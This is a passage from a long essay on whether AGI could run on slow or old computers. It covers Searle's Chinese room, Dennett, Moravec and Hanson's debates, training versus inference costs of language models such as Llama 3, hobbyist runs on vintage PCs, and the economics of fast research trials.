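Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, raised several objections to the example, one of which was that most intelligence tests are timed, so a faster thinker would score higher. This is true, but it only shows that the tests have a deadline. The dog would fail even with unlimited time, unlike a person who knows the answers but doesn't finish.

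Yampolskiy's comparison with an old processor has the same problem. An Intel 286, a chip from the 1980s, is too slow to recognise live speech but would be fast enough if it were sped up. He assumes that the chip already has a good speech program. Without one, speeding up the chip would not make its output more accurate.

Yampolskiy's best point is about training. People have taught animals some sign language and basic arithmetic, and teachers have used different methods and more time to succeed with pupils whom others had given up on. He thought a dog might learn to play decent chess if somebody could train it for thousands of years, since its brain is a neural network much like a human one. He anticipated the objection that dogs lack the necessary brain structures, and replied that some people have near-normal abilities despite missing most of their brain. That is weak evidence about dogs,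 because what remains is still a human brain. He wrote that the argument about the dog would remain speculation until somebody tested it on an accurately simulated dog.

But thousands of years of training would change the dog. In the terms used here, training replaces a weaker program with a better one, and faster machines might make that possible in a reasonable time. So the dog example is a good argument against waiting for an existing program to become intelligent, though it is a poor argument against using faster machines to train a new one.

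Hutter raised a related worry that AGI may still be far away if progress in AI has come mainly from better hardware and speed is separate from intelligence, though he called this "a lot of ifs". The worry also doesn't account for the feedback reply, that better hardware may have helped people find better programs.

*Complexity no Bar to AI* imagines an ant with billions of years to live and galaxies full of notebooks. The ant could perhaps come to understand human civilisation, but the essay objects that the understanding would be in the notebooks, not in the ant, and asks how anybody got the ant to use them well. The second question is the harder one for the slow-version argument, because time and paper are enough to carry out a good set of rules, but the ant needs to have the rules first.

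### Whether a very slow mind is a mind

Even if a slow machine gave all the right answers, some philosophers would deny that it was thinking. In Scientific American (1990), John Searle imagined himself in a room with baskets of Chinese symbols and written rules for handling them. He doesn't understand Chinese, but by following the rules he produces replies that a Chinese speaker would take for a fellow speaker's. Searle held that nothing in the room understands the conversation. *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?* argues that a program alone can't constitute a mind, because programs consist only of formal rules, whereas thoughts have content.

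Searle's Chinese room would be extremely slow. Moravec (1998) estimated that matching a person takes about 10<sup>14</sup> instructions a second, so someone carrying out one instruction a second by hand would need about three million years to produce one second of thought. According to *Could a Machine Think?* (Churchland and Churchland, 1990), Searle answers that speed is irrelevant to why nothing in the room seems to understand, because a slow thinker should still be a real thinker.

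Searle therefore accepts something close to premise 2. Like a believer in the slow-version argument, he finds something missing in a slow machine and concludes that a fast one would lack it too. But he accepts that the machine's answers are correct and denies only that it understands them. So even if he is right, AGI is still possible, since the term covers any system that can do the tasks, whether or not it understands them. Searle was enthusiastic about using computers as tools for studying the mind, which he called weak AI.

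Churchland and Churchland answered with a parallel argument about light. In 1864 James Clerk Maxwell suggested that light consists of electromagnetic waves. The Churchlands imagined a critic who tests this by waving a magnet up and down in a dark room. According to Maxwell, the magnet produces electromagnetic waves, but the room stays dark, so the critic concludes that such waves can't be light. Maxwell could reply that the magnet moves too slowly by a factor of about 10<sup>15</sup>. The critic would then say that frequency is irrelevant, since the room already contains everything essential to light according to Maxwell's theory.

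Maxwell would be right. The room contains the same kind of thing as light, but at one wave a second, each wave is about 300,000 kilometres long, and no human eye could detect it. If thinking is like this, a very slow AGI might be a mind but not look like one. That would support premise 2 and make premise 5 less informative.

The parallel doesn't show that thinking is like this. Churchland and Churchland agreed with Searle that the room doesn't understand Chinese, but they argued that he had assumed without proving that following formal rules can never amount to understanding. They thought only research could settle the matter. Somebody on Searle's side could answer that the two magnets differ in frequency, which is a physical property, whereas a program is defined by its form alone, and running it faster doesn't change its form. This reply seems reasonable, but it still assumes that form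 is never enough for understanding.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought speed mattered for a more practical reason. In *Fast Thinking* (1987), he argued that a creature isn't intelligent in practice if it can't work out what is happening around it in time to look after itself. Like Hutter later, he thought only relative speed counts. In a universe where everything important happened a hundred times more slowly, an intelligent creature could be a hundred times slower without losing anything.

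Dennett separated two claims that he thought Searle's supporters often confused. One is that no program could ever produce a mind, which he considered incoherent. The other is that no electronic digital computer could control the swift, intelligent behaviour of a normal person. He thought this might turn out to be true, because the right program might exist but run too slowly. He compared this with defending a missile shield on the grounds that somebody could certainly write the software, even though it would run a thousand times too slowly to intercept anything.

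Dennett's evidence for the second claim was thin. He cited an estimate by the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski that the brain performs 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, 100,000 times more than the parallel computers of the day. Supercomputers reached that rate in 2008. Dennett fell back on the idea that single neurons might compute with their molecules, so that no simulation could keep up, but he admitted that this argument was "inconclusive at best". The neuroscientist Rodolfo Llinás had told him that a neuron couldn't pass on the results of such fast molecular computation quickly enough to benefit from it.

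Dennett also imagined two machines running the same program, one of them made of beer cans and string and a million times slower. Both compute the same function, but only the fast one can guide a body through the world, and he thought people might call it "literally a mind" for that reason. Searle could object that whether something is a mind would then depend on its surroundings, since the beer cans would qualify in a slow enough universe. Dennett would probably have accepted that consequence. In a later exchange in the *New York Review of Books*, he complained that Searle had never answered *Fast Thinking*.

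For the slow-version argument, the choice between them matters less than what an observer asks the machine to do. If AGI has to cope with the world at human speed, as Dennett's standard requires, premise 2 is false, because a slow enough machine fails however good its program. If it only has to give the same answers eventually, premise 2 survives, and the fair place to look for a slow AGI is in work like proofs, where delay doesn't matter. Dennett didn't think slow hardware would refute a theory of intelligence either, but he expected it to seriously limit researchers' ability to test their theories with realistic experiments.

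## Being able to run a program and having it

A slow machine can run an AGI only if somebody has the program. If the program learns, somebody has to train it first, which takes far more compute than running it afterwards. Language models, which learn to continue a text by predicting what comes next, are a good example because some developers have published the figures needed to compare the two amounts.

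### The cost of training and the cost of use

A language model reads and writes in word-pieces, which are short words or parts of longer ones. To produce one, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each of the model's parameters, the numbers that training has set. A model with N parameters therefore needs about 2N operations per word-piece.

In training, the computer has the model predict each word-piece of a real text, which again takes 2N operations. It then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to improve the prediction. *CWM* (2025), a paper on a model that writes computer code, explains that this backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward one because the computer has to calculate the effects of changing both the parameters and the inputs they act on. Training therefore takes about 6N operations per word-piece,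 or 6ND for a text of D word-pieces.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) gives both approximations. They leave out some work that grows with the length of text the model looks back at, so they are most accurate for large models and short texts, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) points out. An error of even a factor of two would hardly matter here, because the ratio is so large:

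6ND ÷ 2N = 3D

The number of parameters cancels out. Training costs as much as producing three times as many word-pieces as the model learned from.

Llama 3, a family of models from Meta, is a convenient example because anyone can download the parameters. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes versions with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters. According to *Efficient allocation of image recognition and LLM tasks on multi-GPU system* (2025), they learned from over 15 trillion word-pieces. For the smallest version:

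- Producing one word-piece takes 2 × 8 billion = 16 billion operations.
- Training takes 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion = 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations.

A machine that does a billion operations a second would therefore need 16 seconds per word-piece to run the model and about 23 million years to train it. A 150-word answer (roughly 200 word-pieces) would take just under an hour, plus 16 seconds for each word-piece of the question.

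The approximation fits Meta's own figure for the largest version, a training budget of 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Dividing that by 6 × 405 billion gives 15.6 trillion word-pieces, which agrees with "over 15 trillion".

Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, describes a chip built to run a slightly later model of the same size, with its parameters stored less precisely. At 17,000 word-pieces a second, the chip would take 84 years to produce 45 trillion of them (three times 15 trillion).

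The gap matters most for machines that existed before the model did. Moravec wrote in 1998 that supercomputers did about a billion calculations a second in 1990, and that the best ones of his own day did a trillion. Supercomputers reached 1,000 trillion in 2008. If each had spent all its time on the 8-billion-parameter model, and had enough memory, the times would have been:

| Machine | Operations a second | To produce one word-piece | To train the model |
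|---|---|---|---|
| Supercomputer of 1990 | 1 billion | 16 seconds | 23 million years |
| Best supercomputer of 1998 | 1 trillion | 0.016 seconds | 23,000 years |
| Best supercomputer of 2008 | 1,000 trillion | 0.000016 seconds | 23 years |

In 1998 the best machine in the world could have used this model to write faster than anyone can read, but it could not have trained the model in any useful time. A time traveller with a copy of the parameters could have demonstrated the model that afternoon, but the design and the training text alone would not have been enough to do so.

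Developers can also use more computation in training without making the model slower to run. Qwen3-8B, another model with 8 billion parameters, was trained on 36 trillion word-pieces, which *ÜberWeb* (2026) estimates took 1.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. The billion-operation machine would need 55 million years to train it, but still only 16 seconds per word-piece to run it.

Moravec saw the advantage of this in 1998. He wrote that developers had trained the text and speech programs of the time over months or years, but every customer's copy was "born" fully educated. He expected big computers at the factory, perhaps a thousand times as powerful as the ones in the robots, to do the training. He was right about the arrangement, but training Llama 3 would have required a much more powerful computer. The 1998 supercomputer in the table is a thousand times faster than the machine that takes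 16 seconds per word-piece, and it would have taken 23,000 years to train Llama 3.

All these figures are for one known way of getting a program, and other ways may take less computation. A person who took in 200 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would reach about 1.4 billion words by the age of twenty. Llama 3 learned from thousands of times more. McCarthy could have used this comparison as evidence for his rule that heavy computation shows a lack of understanding. In 2007 he expected a machine that learns like a child to work eventually, but he wrote that the programs of the time didn't understand language well enough to learn much by reading. Language models got past that obstacle by training on an enormous amount of text. The comparison with people isn't entirely fair, since evolution had already shaped the brain that does the learning. The ratio doesn't rule out an unnoticed route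 to AGI that takes little computation, but it does show that a program can be easy to run on a machine that could never have produced it.

### Recent language models on old computers

Hobbyists and companies have tested the easy part, running a program they already have, on old computers. In December 2024 the company EXO Labs bought a Windows 98 computer on eBay for £118.88 and used it to run a language model that wrote stories (*Running Llama on Windows 98*). Its processor ran at 350 MHz, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI language model runs on a Windows 98 system with Pentium II*. A few months later Yeo (2025) did the same on several machines running DOS, an even older operating system.

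Both used small models that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had trained on simple stories, and both adapted his program for running them, which is about 700 lines long. Yeo called the adaptation a weekend job and gave Karpathy most of the credit. EXO copied the model from a modern laptop over a network cable. AIToolly's *Soul Player C64* (2026) describes a still more extreme case, a model with 25,000 parameters on an unmodified Commodore 64, a home computer from 1982. The table gives the largest model that each machine is known to have run:

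| Computer | Processor speed | Memory | Parameters | Word-pieces a second | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commodore 64 | 1 MHz | 64 KB | 25,000 | 0.017 | AIToolly |
| 486 PC, 1990s | 66 MHz | 32 MB | 260,000 | 2.08 | Yeo |
| Toshiba laptop, 1996 | 200 MHz | 96 MB | 15 million | 0.43 | Yeo |
| Windows 98 PC | 350 MHz | 128 MB | 15 million | 1.03 | EXO Labs |
| Pentium III PC, 2001 | 667 MHz | 512 MB | 42 million | 0.89 | Yeo |
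| ThinkPad laptop, 2004 | 1.7 GHz | 2 GB | 110 million | 1.71 | Yeo |

The Windows 98 machine was just as capable of making up a story when it was new, but nobody had the program for another quarter of a century. Somebody in 1998 might have argued that if an ordinary PC could make up a story, a programmer would already have made one do it, and that since nobody had seen this, it must be impossible. That argument has the same form as the slow-version argument, and its conclusion would have been false.

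The ratio of 3D also gives a rough estimate of the computation needed for training. If the 15-million-parameter model was trained on 300 million word-pieces, training would have taken as much computation as producing 900 million, which would take the Windows 98 machine 28 years at its measured speed. A supercomputer of the time could have done it, but nobody knew there was any reason to try.

None of these models is anywhere near AGI. According to its description, the Commodore 64 project's model produces broken sentences, and one reader in the discussion under adunk's *Soul Player C64* (2026) doubted whether that counts as working at all. SupraLabs, which makes small models, reported that a user had run one with 50 million parameters on a 26-year-old 1 GHz Athlon at 1.3 word-pieces a second, and had called it "somewhat silly and inconsistent". EXO's post claims that if AI runs on 25-year-old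 hardware it runs anywhere, which is a big claim to base on a model that tells simple stories. The demonstrations refute the general rule that somebody will soon make a computer do whatever it can do, but they can't show that an AGI program would fit on the same machines.

Somewhat newer machines can run much better models. *Benchmarking llama.cpp on legacy hardware* tests a 7-billion-parameter model on machines including a 2011 laptop with 8 GB of memory. A forum post, *Is it possible to prevent AGI?*, claims that almost any computer of the past decade with 4 GB can hold a conversation at least as well as a ten-year-old. It also argues that too many computers can already run AGI. The post dismisses estimates based on simulating the brain, using researcher Steven Byrnes's comparison that simulating neurons to get intelligence is like multiplying two numbers by simulating every transistor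 in a pocket calculator. This is a good reason to treat such estimates as too high, but it doesn't show how low the true figure is. Holding a conversation is also only a small part of what AGI has to do.

In *ATTN/11*, dbrll also did the training on an old machine, a PDP-11/34A minicomputer from the 1970s. The model was a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, with 1,216 parameters. After 5.5 minutes of training, it could reverse a string of eight digits. If each of the 350 training steps used a single string, the model learned from 2,800 digits, so the ratio of 3D was a few thousand instead of tens of trillions.

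This case supports McCarthy better than the others do. The PDP-11 was fast enough to train the model as well as run it, and the missing piece in the 1970s was the transformer, which dates from 2017. But dbrll used modern tools as well as thought to speed up the training. A first version, written in Fortran, would have taken about 6.5 hours on the real machine. Choosing separate learning rates (how far each correction moves the parameters) by hand for different parts of the model cut this to an estimated 2.5 hours, and rewriting the program in the machine's own instructions with simpler arithmetic brought it down to 5.5 minutes. Before that rewrite, dbrll worked out the arithmetic in a modern programming system that shows every intermediate value, and also had help from AI tools. Somebody in 1975 would have had to do all this on the PDP-11, while sharing it with other users.

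They would also have had little reason to continue. A few lines of ordinary code reverse eight digits instantly, and seeing a machine learn to do it in five minutes would have given them no reason to think a vastly larger one could write an essay. A good idea tried at too small a scale may look much like a bad one, which is one reason the speed of repeated trials matters.

### Memory

Premise 3 is that existing computers have enough memory, and the old machines show how this can be false. Karpathy's program stores each parameter in four bytes, so the model with 15 million parameters takes up 60 MB. Yeo's 486 had 32 MB and has no result for that model, not even a slow one. The Toshiba laptop ran that model but has no result for the one with 42 million parameters, which needs 168 MB. A missing result doesn't always mean that the computer had too little memory, though. Yeo's 2024 desktop had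 128 GB and still failed to load the two largest models, apparently because of a fault in the old software.

A disk can sometimes replace the missing memory. EXO estimated that its Windows 98 machine could run a model with a billion parameters by reading them from disk, at 0.0093 word-pieces a second, or nearly two minutes each. It based this on timings of the disk and of a piece of the model small enough to fit in memory, and had not yet run the whole model. If the estimate is right, a program can run without enough memory as long as the disk is large enough, but it runs even more slowly, because the computer has to go through all the parameters again for every word-piece.

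Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each word-piece, so they need less compute than other models of their size. VIDRAFT's *VKUE* describes one that uses about 3 billion of its 34.7 billion parameters at a time, and reports a speed of 17 word-pieces a second on a computer without a graphics chip. The computer must still store all the parameters, so an old machine with little memory would be poorly suited to such a model, even with a lot of time to run it.

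Old machines usually had that balance. Moravec noted in 1998 that computers of every period had about one byte of memory for each calculation they could do in a second. Machines with less memory seem fast but can run only small programs, while machines with more can run large programs, but unpleasantly slowly. The first Macintosh, from 1984, had an eighth of a megabyte and seemed very fast. A later model with the same speed and four megabytes was "intolerably slow". Moravec explained that buyers kept the balance by asking whether their next dollar would be better spent on speed or memory.

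This is a problem for the slow-version argument. A balanced computer that can hold a language model in memory can usually run it at a tolerable speed, so one that would be a million times too slow usually can't hold it. Suppose a machine has one byte of memory for each operation per second, and a language model fills that memory at one byte per parameter. Each parameter needs two operations per word-piece, so the machine takes two seconds per word-piece, whatever its size. The measurements above are close to this. The Toshiba took 2.3 seconds per word-piece with the largest model it ran, the Windows 98 PC about one second, and the Pentium III PC 1.1 seconds.

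The Commodore 64 is an extreme example. At its measured speed, it would do roughly 800 of Llama 3's operations a second, so the version with 8 billion parameters would take about seven months per word-piece. But the parameters would fill its memory about 120,000 times over, even at one byte each. The supercomputer of 1990 had a similar but smaller problem. It had about a billion bytes of memory, while the same model needs 16 billion at two bytes per parameter, or 4 billion at half a byte. Its 16 seconds per word-piece would therefore have been possible only with heavy use of disks.

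Moravec's estimate for the brain had the same balance. He allowed one byte for each of its 100 trillion connections, which makes 100 million megabytes of memory to go with his 100 million MIPS. The largest supercomputers of 1998 could have a trillion bytes, a hundredth of that. So even if somebody had written a 100-trillion-byte program, the best machine could not have held it in memory, although it was only a few dozen times too slow. The shortage disappears if the brain stores its knowledge inefficiently or if AGI needs much less knowledge, but nobody could check this in 1998 without having the program.

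Training needs more memory as well as more compute. In dbrll's project, running the model takes two bytes per parameter, but training takes eight, because the machine also stores a more precise copy of each parameter and the next correction to it. dbrll avoided a common method that adjusts the size of each correction automatically, partly because it would have needed two more numbers per parameter. A computer may therefore have enough memory to run a trained program but not to train it.

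### Who would have paid for a slow run

Premise 4 also depends on somebody being willing to pay. Moravec doubted in 1998 that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar supercomputer to develop one imitation human, but Villa thought it worth the price just to prove that human-level AI was possible. Villa pointed out, in the commentary that Hanson also contributed to, that serious thinkers such as the physicist Roger Penrose still doubted this. Villa also argued that if a twenty-million-dollar machine came close to human level, one costing thirty or forty million might go beyond it and could help design cheaper and more powerful successors.

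Moravec thought that the cost would be at least hundreds of millions, because whoever buys such a computer also has to keep it supplied with work and support. He also rejected Villa's comparison with spending on particle physics. Physicists who split atoms, he wrote, had seemed like harmless eccentrics and received very little money until the atomic bomb. Governments had spent heavily on AI in the 1960s, hoping for automatic translation, help in managing a nuclear war and, in the Soviet Union, a computer-run economy. By his account, the machines were so underpowered that even this money couldn't make up the difference. McCarthy's supporters could attribute the same failures to a shortage of ideas.

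Moravec and Villa were partly talking about different costs, one for developing the program and the other for running it. A person who already had the program in 1998 could have paid for time on a supercomputer instead of buying one. Spread over four years, a price of $20 million comes to about $14,000 a day. At 3 million MIPS, against the 100 million that Moravec thought a person needed, an hour of human thinking would have taken 33 hours and cost about $19,000, not counting upkeep or the memory the machine lacked. Villa was surely right that somebody would have paid this to settle the question. But developing an imitation human, which is what Moravec had written about, would have taken up the machine for years with no assurance of success.

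He had another reason not to campaign for the money. Doubling the money spent only doubles the computing power, but he thought the power available at a given price was doubling every year. On that trend, a machine that cost twenty million dollars would cost $625,000 five years later. He preferred to spend his time "hacking patiently towards AI around 2020". So somebody who is confident of success can still decide to wait, and while people wait, there is no slow AGI to see. This reasoning explains a delay in looking for the program better than a delay in running one that already exists.

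The price soon fell far enough to weaken even that explanation. J. Storrs Hall, writing for the Foresight Institute in 2009, reported that graphics chips costing about $500 could do a couple of trillion operations a second. He thought a hobbyist could therefore afford a machine with the computing power Moravec had estimated for a human, and said he would be happy to try to build an AI on one. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had gone further and kept insisting that existing computers were adequate.

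If Hall or Minsky was right, cost no longer prevented anyone from running an AGI program, and there was no AGI because nobody had such a program. Hall wrote in 2007 that working algorithms for general intelligence did not exist. He blamed this partly on early researchers' lack of computing power, which led them to favour methods that ran quickly on the computers they had and to spend a great deal of effort speeding up programs before they knew whether the underlying methods could produce intelligence.

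## Why finding a program takes fast trials

If nobody has a program for AGI, the time it takes to run one matters less than the time it takes to find one. The feedback reply treats the search as a series of trials, and a simple formula gives its length:

development time = number of sequential trials × (running time + thinking time)

Running time is how long the computer takes to run one trial. Thinking time is how long people take to study the result and decide what to change. Only sequential trials count, because trials that don't depend on each other can run at the same time on different machines.

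### Where more speed stops helping

By Moravec's 1976 estimates, a PDP-10 would need 160,000 seconds, or about 44 hours, to process one photograph fully. If each trial of a program takes that long, a thousand trials take about five years of machine time. On a machine 100,000 times faster, they take 27 minutes.

This overstates the case for speed because it leaves out the time the researchers spend thinking. If they need a day to think about each result, the project takes 7.8 years on the PDP-10 and 2.7 years on the faster machine. A computer 100,000 times as fast makes the whole project less than three times as fast. McCarthy could fairly say that somebody who started in 1976 would have finished by 1984.

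But one photograph is a poor test of a program for seeing, since a program that copes with one picture may fail on the next. If each trial uses 1,000 photographs, a single run takes the PDP-10 about five years. The table gives the length of the whole project, with 1,000 trials and a day of thinking after each:

| Machine | One photograph per trial | 1,000 photographs per trial |
|---|---|---|
| PDP-10 | 7.8 years | 5,073 years |
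| 10 times faster | 3.2 years | 510 years |
| 1,000 times faster | 2.7 years | 7.8 years |
| 100,000 times faster | 2.7 years | 2.8 years |

Once a run takes less than a day, researchers spend more of the project thinking than running trials, and even an infinitely fast computer could at most halve the project's length. In general, a faster computer can speed up the project by a factor of at most 1 plus the ratio of running time to thinking time. That limit is 2.85 for the short trials and about 1,850 for the long ones. The feedback reply is therefore weak if researchers can learn what they need from runs of a day or two, and very strong if they need runs of several years.

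Thinking time also depends on how quickly results come back. McCarthy made this case in a memo to a colleague at MIT, 17 years before he argued with Moravec. *A Time Sharing Operator Program for our Projected IBM 709* (McCarthy, 1959) proposed a way for many people to use one computer at once. Its section *A Quick Service Computer* describes how, at the time, a programmer handed in a job that needed about three minutes of computing and got the result 3 to 36 hours later. To find an error, the programmer might have to look at 20 of the 1,000 numbers the program had stored, without knowing in advance which 20. Asking for them one at a time would have taken at least 60 hours, so programmers printed everything and left most of it unread.

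McCarthy wanted to cut the response time to about a second for some purposes, by having the computer serve other users while one was thinking. He guessed that people would get programs working five times as fast, partly because the program would still be fresh in their minds. He also observed that most users wrote their own program and solved their problem with a single run once it worked, so nearly all the computer's time went into getting the program to work. Early computer designers had expected most of that time to go to running finished programs on new data.

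That is very close to the feedback reply, but it doesn't contradict what McCarthy wrote in 1976. The delays of 1959 came from queues and operators, and a shared computer returns results sooner even though it does each calculation more slowly. McCarthy could want quick results and still think the processors were fast enough, as long as researchers could learn what they needed from short runs.

Moravec expected faster machines to reduce thinking time as well. With more power, he wrote, programs could take over making code efficient, and better tools would help people build still better ones. If the computer changes the program as well as testing it, thinking time almost disappears and extra speed keeps helping. This already happens within a training run, where the computer corrects the parameters over and over without anyone looking at them.

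### Waiting for a faster computer

Another reason not to start a five-year computing job is that computers improve. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (December 1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues calculated when it is better to wait than to start immediately. They used a version of Moore's law in which the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months.

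Suppose a job would take N months on a machine bought today. Somebody who waits s months and then buys a new machine will finish after

s + N × 2<sup>−s/18</sup> months.

Each month of waiting shortens the job by about 3.8 percent. A month's wait therefore saves about a month and a half on a 40-month job, which makes it worth waiting, but only about three weeks on a 20-month job, which is better started now. A short wait saves as much time as it takes when the job is 18/ln 2 months long, or about 26. Anyone with a longer job will finish soonest by waiting until a new machine could do it in 26 months, then starting.

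In one of the paper's examples, a job that would take 41.2 months should be delayed by a year. A machine bought then needs 26 months, so the job finishes more than three months earlier than if it had started immediately. The saving grows quickly for longer jobs. By the same formula, a job that would take 1,000 years should wait 13 years and will finish after 15. Training the smallest Llama 3 model would have taken the supercomputer of 1990 about 23 million years, so its owner should have waited until 2025 to begin. Meta released the model in 2024. The close match is partly luck, since Meta's budget was unrelated to the price of that supercomputer.

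*Simulations* (2012) gives the same rule for scientific computing but warns that Moore's law is an extrapolation and will fail at some point. If computers stopped improving, there would be no reason to wait. People sometimes have good reasons to start even while computers are improving. *Computational Asteroseismology*, a thesis on the vibrations of stars, relied on a purpose-built parallel computer. Processor speeds quadrupled soon after its builders finished it, but by then they had a working method.

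In *The longest training run*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues (2022) applied similar reasoning to AI. They assumed that a developer has a fixed budget and wants to do as much computation as possible by a deadline. If price-performance grows at a continuous rate g, the best length for the run is again 1/g. They estimated that the price-performance of chips was doubling every 2.46 years, which makes the longest sensible run about 3.6 years. When they also allowed for improvements in training methods, it fell to 1.2 years. With later estimates of both rates, Epoch AI put it at about nine months.

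This reasoning has a gap when applied to a slow AGI. A developer can save a half-finished run and move it to a newer machine, so starting early doesn't have to tie them to an old one. Sevilla and colleagues replied that with a fixed budget, money spent on early hardware still buys less computation than money spent later. A team that started early would also be stuck with its original training method. But someone who already had the finished program and could use a computer at no extra cost would lose nothing by starting it immediately.

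Researchers can also move to faster machines during the search. If their computer doubles in speed every 18 months, and they run the five-year trials from the table with a day's thinking after each, they complete 1,000 trials in about 18 years instead of 5,073. Only 26 of those trials are completed in the first nine years. A second team that waited nine years and then started with the same equipment would finish only about 37 days later.

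This assumes that the early researchers learn only from full-sized trials and that somebody else pays for better computers in the meantime. Neither assumption is quite realistic. Still, a team facing trials that long has little reason to hurry, so an observer who saw no slow AGI during those nine years could infer hardly anything about whether one was possible.

### Ten researchers or a thousand

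Moravec claimed that AI improves as fast as researchers' computers do. Hanson pointed out that, if so, a funder could speed up the field by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and dismissing everyone else. Moravec agreed that moving all the equipment to 1 percent of the sites would have made each computer a hundred times more powerful, equivalent to about seven years of progress, but he thought the political fallout would cut funding by 90 percent. Hanson answered that by Moravec's logic the change would still have been worth making, because a tenth of the money shared among a hundredth of the researchers would give each of them ten times as much.

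Moravec then conceded that if somebody gave a few researchers enormous power overnight, other bottlenecks would appear. A few days later he offered a simple model. A researcher costs $100,000 a year, and so does a workstation of 100 MIPS. AI needs 100 million MIPS, a million times more, and the price of computing halves every year. Twenty halvings cover a factor of a million, so researchers with ordinary workstations succeed in year 20. Dismissing some of them gives the rest better computers and brings the date forward. The last column multiplies the number of researchers by the number of years:

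| Researchers | Power of each computer, in workstations | Year of success | Researcher-years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 20 | 20,000 |
| 500 | 2 | 19 | 9,500 |
| 125 | 8 | 17 | 2,125 |
| 10 | 100 | 14 | 140 |

All four versions spend about $100 million a year on computers. Also spending the saved salaries on computers would bring success at most a year sooner.

Moravec didn't believe the last row. He wrote that ten people could not do enough trial and error in 14 years, because many contributions depend on luck, "and luck depends on having enough lottery tickets". Yet his model leaves out trial and error. In it, the date of success depends only on computer power, and he assumes the researchers will be ready by then.

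Hanson was asking for the missing part when he asked about the number and cost of trials. He wrote that it would be even better to have what economists call a production function, which would give the rate of successful trials for any combination of computing power and staff. One could use this and the expected improvement in hardware to calculate the best research plan. He added that if large teams worked as efficiently as small ones, the best plan would be to stop research at once and hire millions of researchers on the day the hardware became cheap enough.

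Whether more researchers can make up for slow trials depends heavily on whether each trial needs the results of earlier ones. Suppose that AI takes a million independent trials and each researcher does one a week. A thousand researchers would then need 19 years, and ten would need 1,900. But if AI takes 1,000 trials that each depend on the one before, the work takes 19 years however many researchers there are. Hanson's plan of hiring millions would therefore work well only if the trials were independent.

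Hanson also questioned Moravec's evidence. Moravec had shown that progress followed computing power in chess, image analysis, and speech and handwriting recognition. Many AI researchers had avoided those fields because they thought computing power limited them, and had chosen fields where they thought the limit was the amount of knowledge in a program. Moravec replied that human intuition needs both enormous speed and terabytes of accumulated knowledge. Hanson asked whether acquiring that knowledge would also keep pace with hardware, and got no direct answer. If people have to write the knowledge down by hand, they will spend most of the time thinking, and faster computers will hardly shorten that.

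Another commentator, Wlodzislaw Duch, gave the example of the Fifth Generation project, a large AI programme of the 1980s. The project had advertised how many logical inferences its machines would make per second, but in his view it achieved little. This is a fair example against the idea that speed is enough, but the feedback reply requires only that too little speed can hold people back.

### Evolution had slow feedback

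Natural selection produced human intelligence without fast trials. Each trial lasts until an animal breeds or dies without breeding, which takes years for large animals. This seems to refute the claim that finding an intelligent system requires quick feedback.

Moravec told Hanson that AI must be possible with a feasible amount of trial and error, because evolution had produced intelligence with at most about 10<sup>18</sup> "survival experiments", including all the failures. He added that evolution had worked by small steps, each useful in itself, and that engineers could follow the same path while occasionally looking at the biological answers.

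Moravec did not explain how he arrived at his bound of 10<sup>18</sup> lives, and it is hard to defend. Rosenberg, Bar-On and colleagues (2023), in *The global biomass and number of terrestrial arthropods*, estimated that about 10<sup>19</sup> small animals such as mites and springtails live in the world's soil at any one time, which is already ten times his total. Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, cite a very rough estimate that between 10<sup>30</sup> and 10<sup>40</sup> creatures have ever lived. Moravec's figure could be right for our own ancestors and their relatives, since a population of a billion with one generation a year would produce 10<sup>18</sup> lives in a billion years.

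Even on that generous reading, evolution made up for slow feedback with far more time and larger populations than any research group has. Each generation is one round of trials, and a group that completed one round a day would need 2.7 million years to match a billion generations.

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power it would take to repeat evolution on computers. They counted about 10<sup>25</sup> neurons alive at any time, mostly in insects, and assumed a billion years of evolution. Simulating all this in one year would take between 10<sup>31</sup> and 10<sup>44</sup> operations a second, depending on how much detail a simulated neuron needs. (The figures they list for each neuron seem to give about 10<sup>34</sup> at the low end.) The fastest supercomputer at the time did 10<sup>16</sup>, and they thought that another century of Moore's law would not be enough.

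Engineers could avoid much of evolution's waste. Evolution did not select only for intelligence, and it keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal. Much of its selection goes into contests between parasites and immune systems. Shulman and Bostrom thought avoiding this waste might save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude of computation, but they had no good way to choose between these figures. Saving 25 might make the project practical, while saving only 5 would leave it hopeless.

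Shulman and Bostrom also pointed out that any intelligent species that asks how it evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it fails on nearly all others. The number of trials on Earth may therefore be far below the number usually needed. They called this an observation selection effect and concluded that how much it weakens the argument from evolution depends on unsettled questions in probability.

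The online essay *10 quick takes about AGI* treats evolution as an upper limit on how hard the algorithms needed for AGI are to find. One reader replied that the limit is not very useful, because evolution had an unimaginable amount of computation to work with. The author answered that people need far fewer trials, citing engines and computer processors, which people can design but evolution never produced. This seems right, but the examples support it only for machines that people already understand fairly well. Evolution shows that slow trials can be enough when there are a great many of them over a billion years, but the slow-version argument requires them to be enough within a few decades.

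### Running the trials side by side

A funder who can't buy a faster computer can buy a hundred slow ones and test a hundred ideas at once. Moravec himself ran learning programs this way on a few dozen workstations, for weeks at a time, while their users were on holiday.

Running trials on many machines at once works well as long as no trial depends on the result of another. But suppose a program has 50 errors, and each one stops it before it reaches the next. A programmer can't see the second error until they have corrected the first, so the work takes 50 rounds however many machines are available. That comes to about three months of machine time if each run takes 44 hours, and about 250 years if each takes five years. To guess every correction in advance, the programmer would have to try all the combinations, and even with two options for each error there are about 10<sup>15</sup> of them.

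Most research falls between these extremes, because one round of experiments can test many ideas and researchers use the results to choose what to test next. *Computational Asteroseismology*, for example, used a genetic algorithm, which tests a population of candidate solutions at once, then combines the best ones to make the next population. A parallel computer speeds up each generation, but the generations still have to run one after another.

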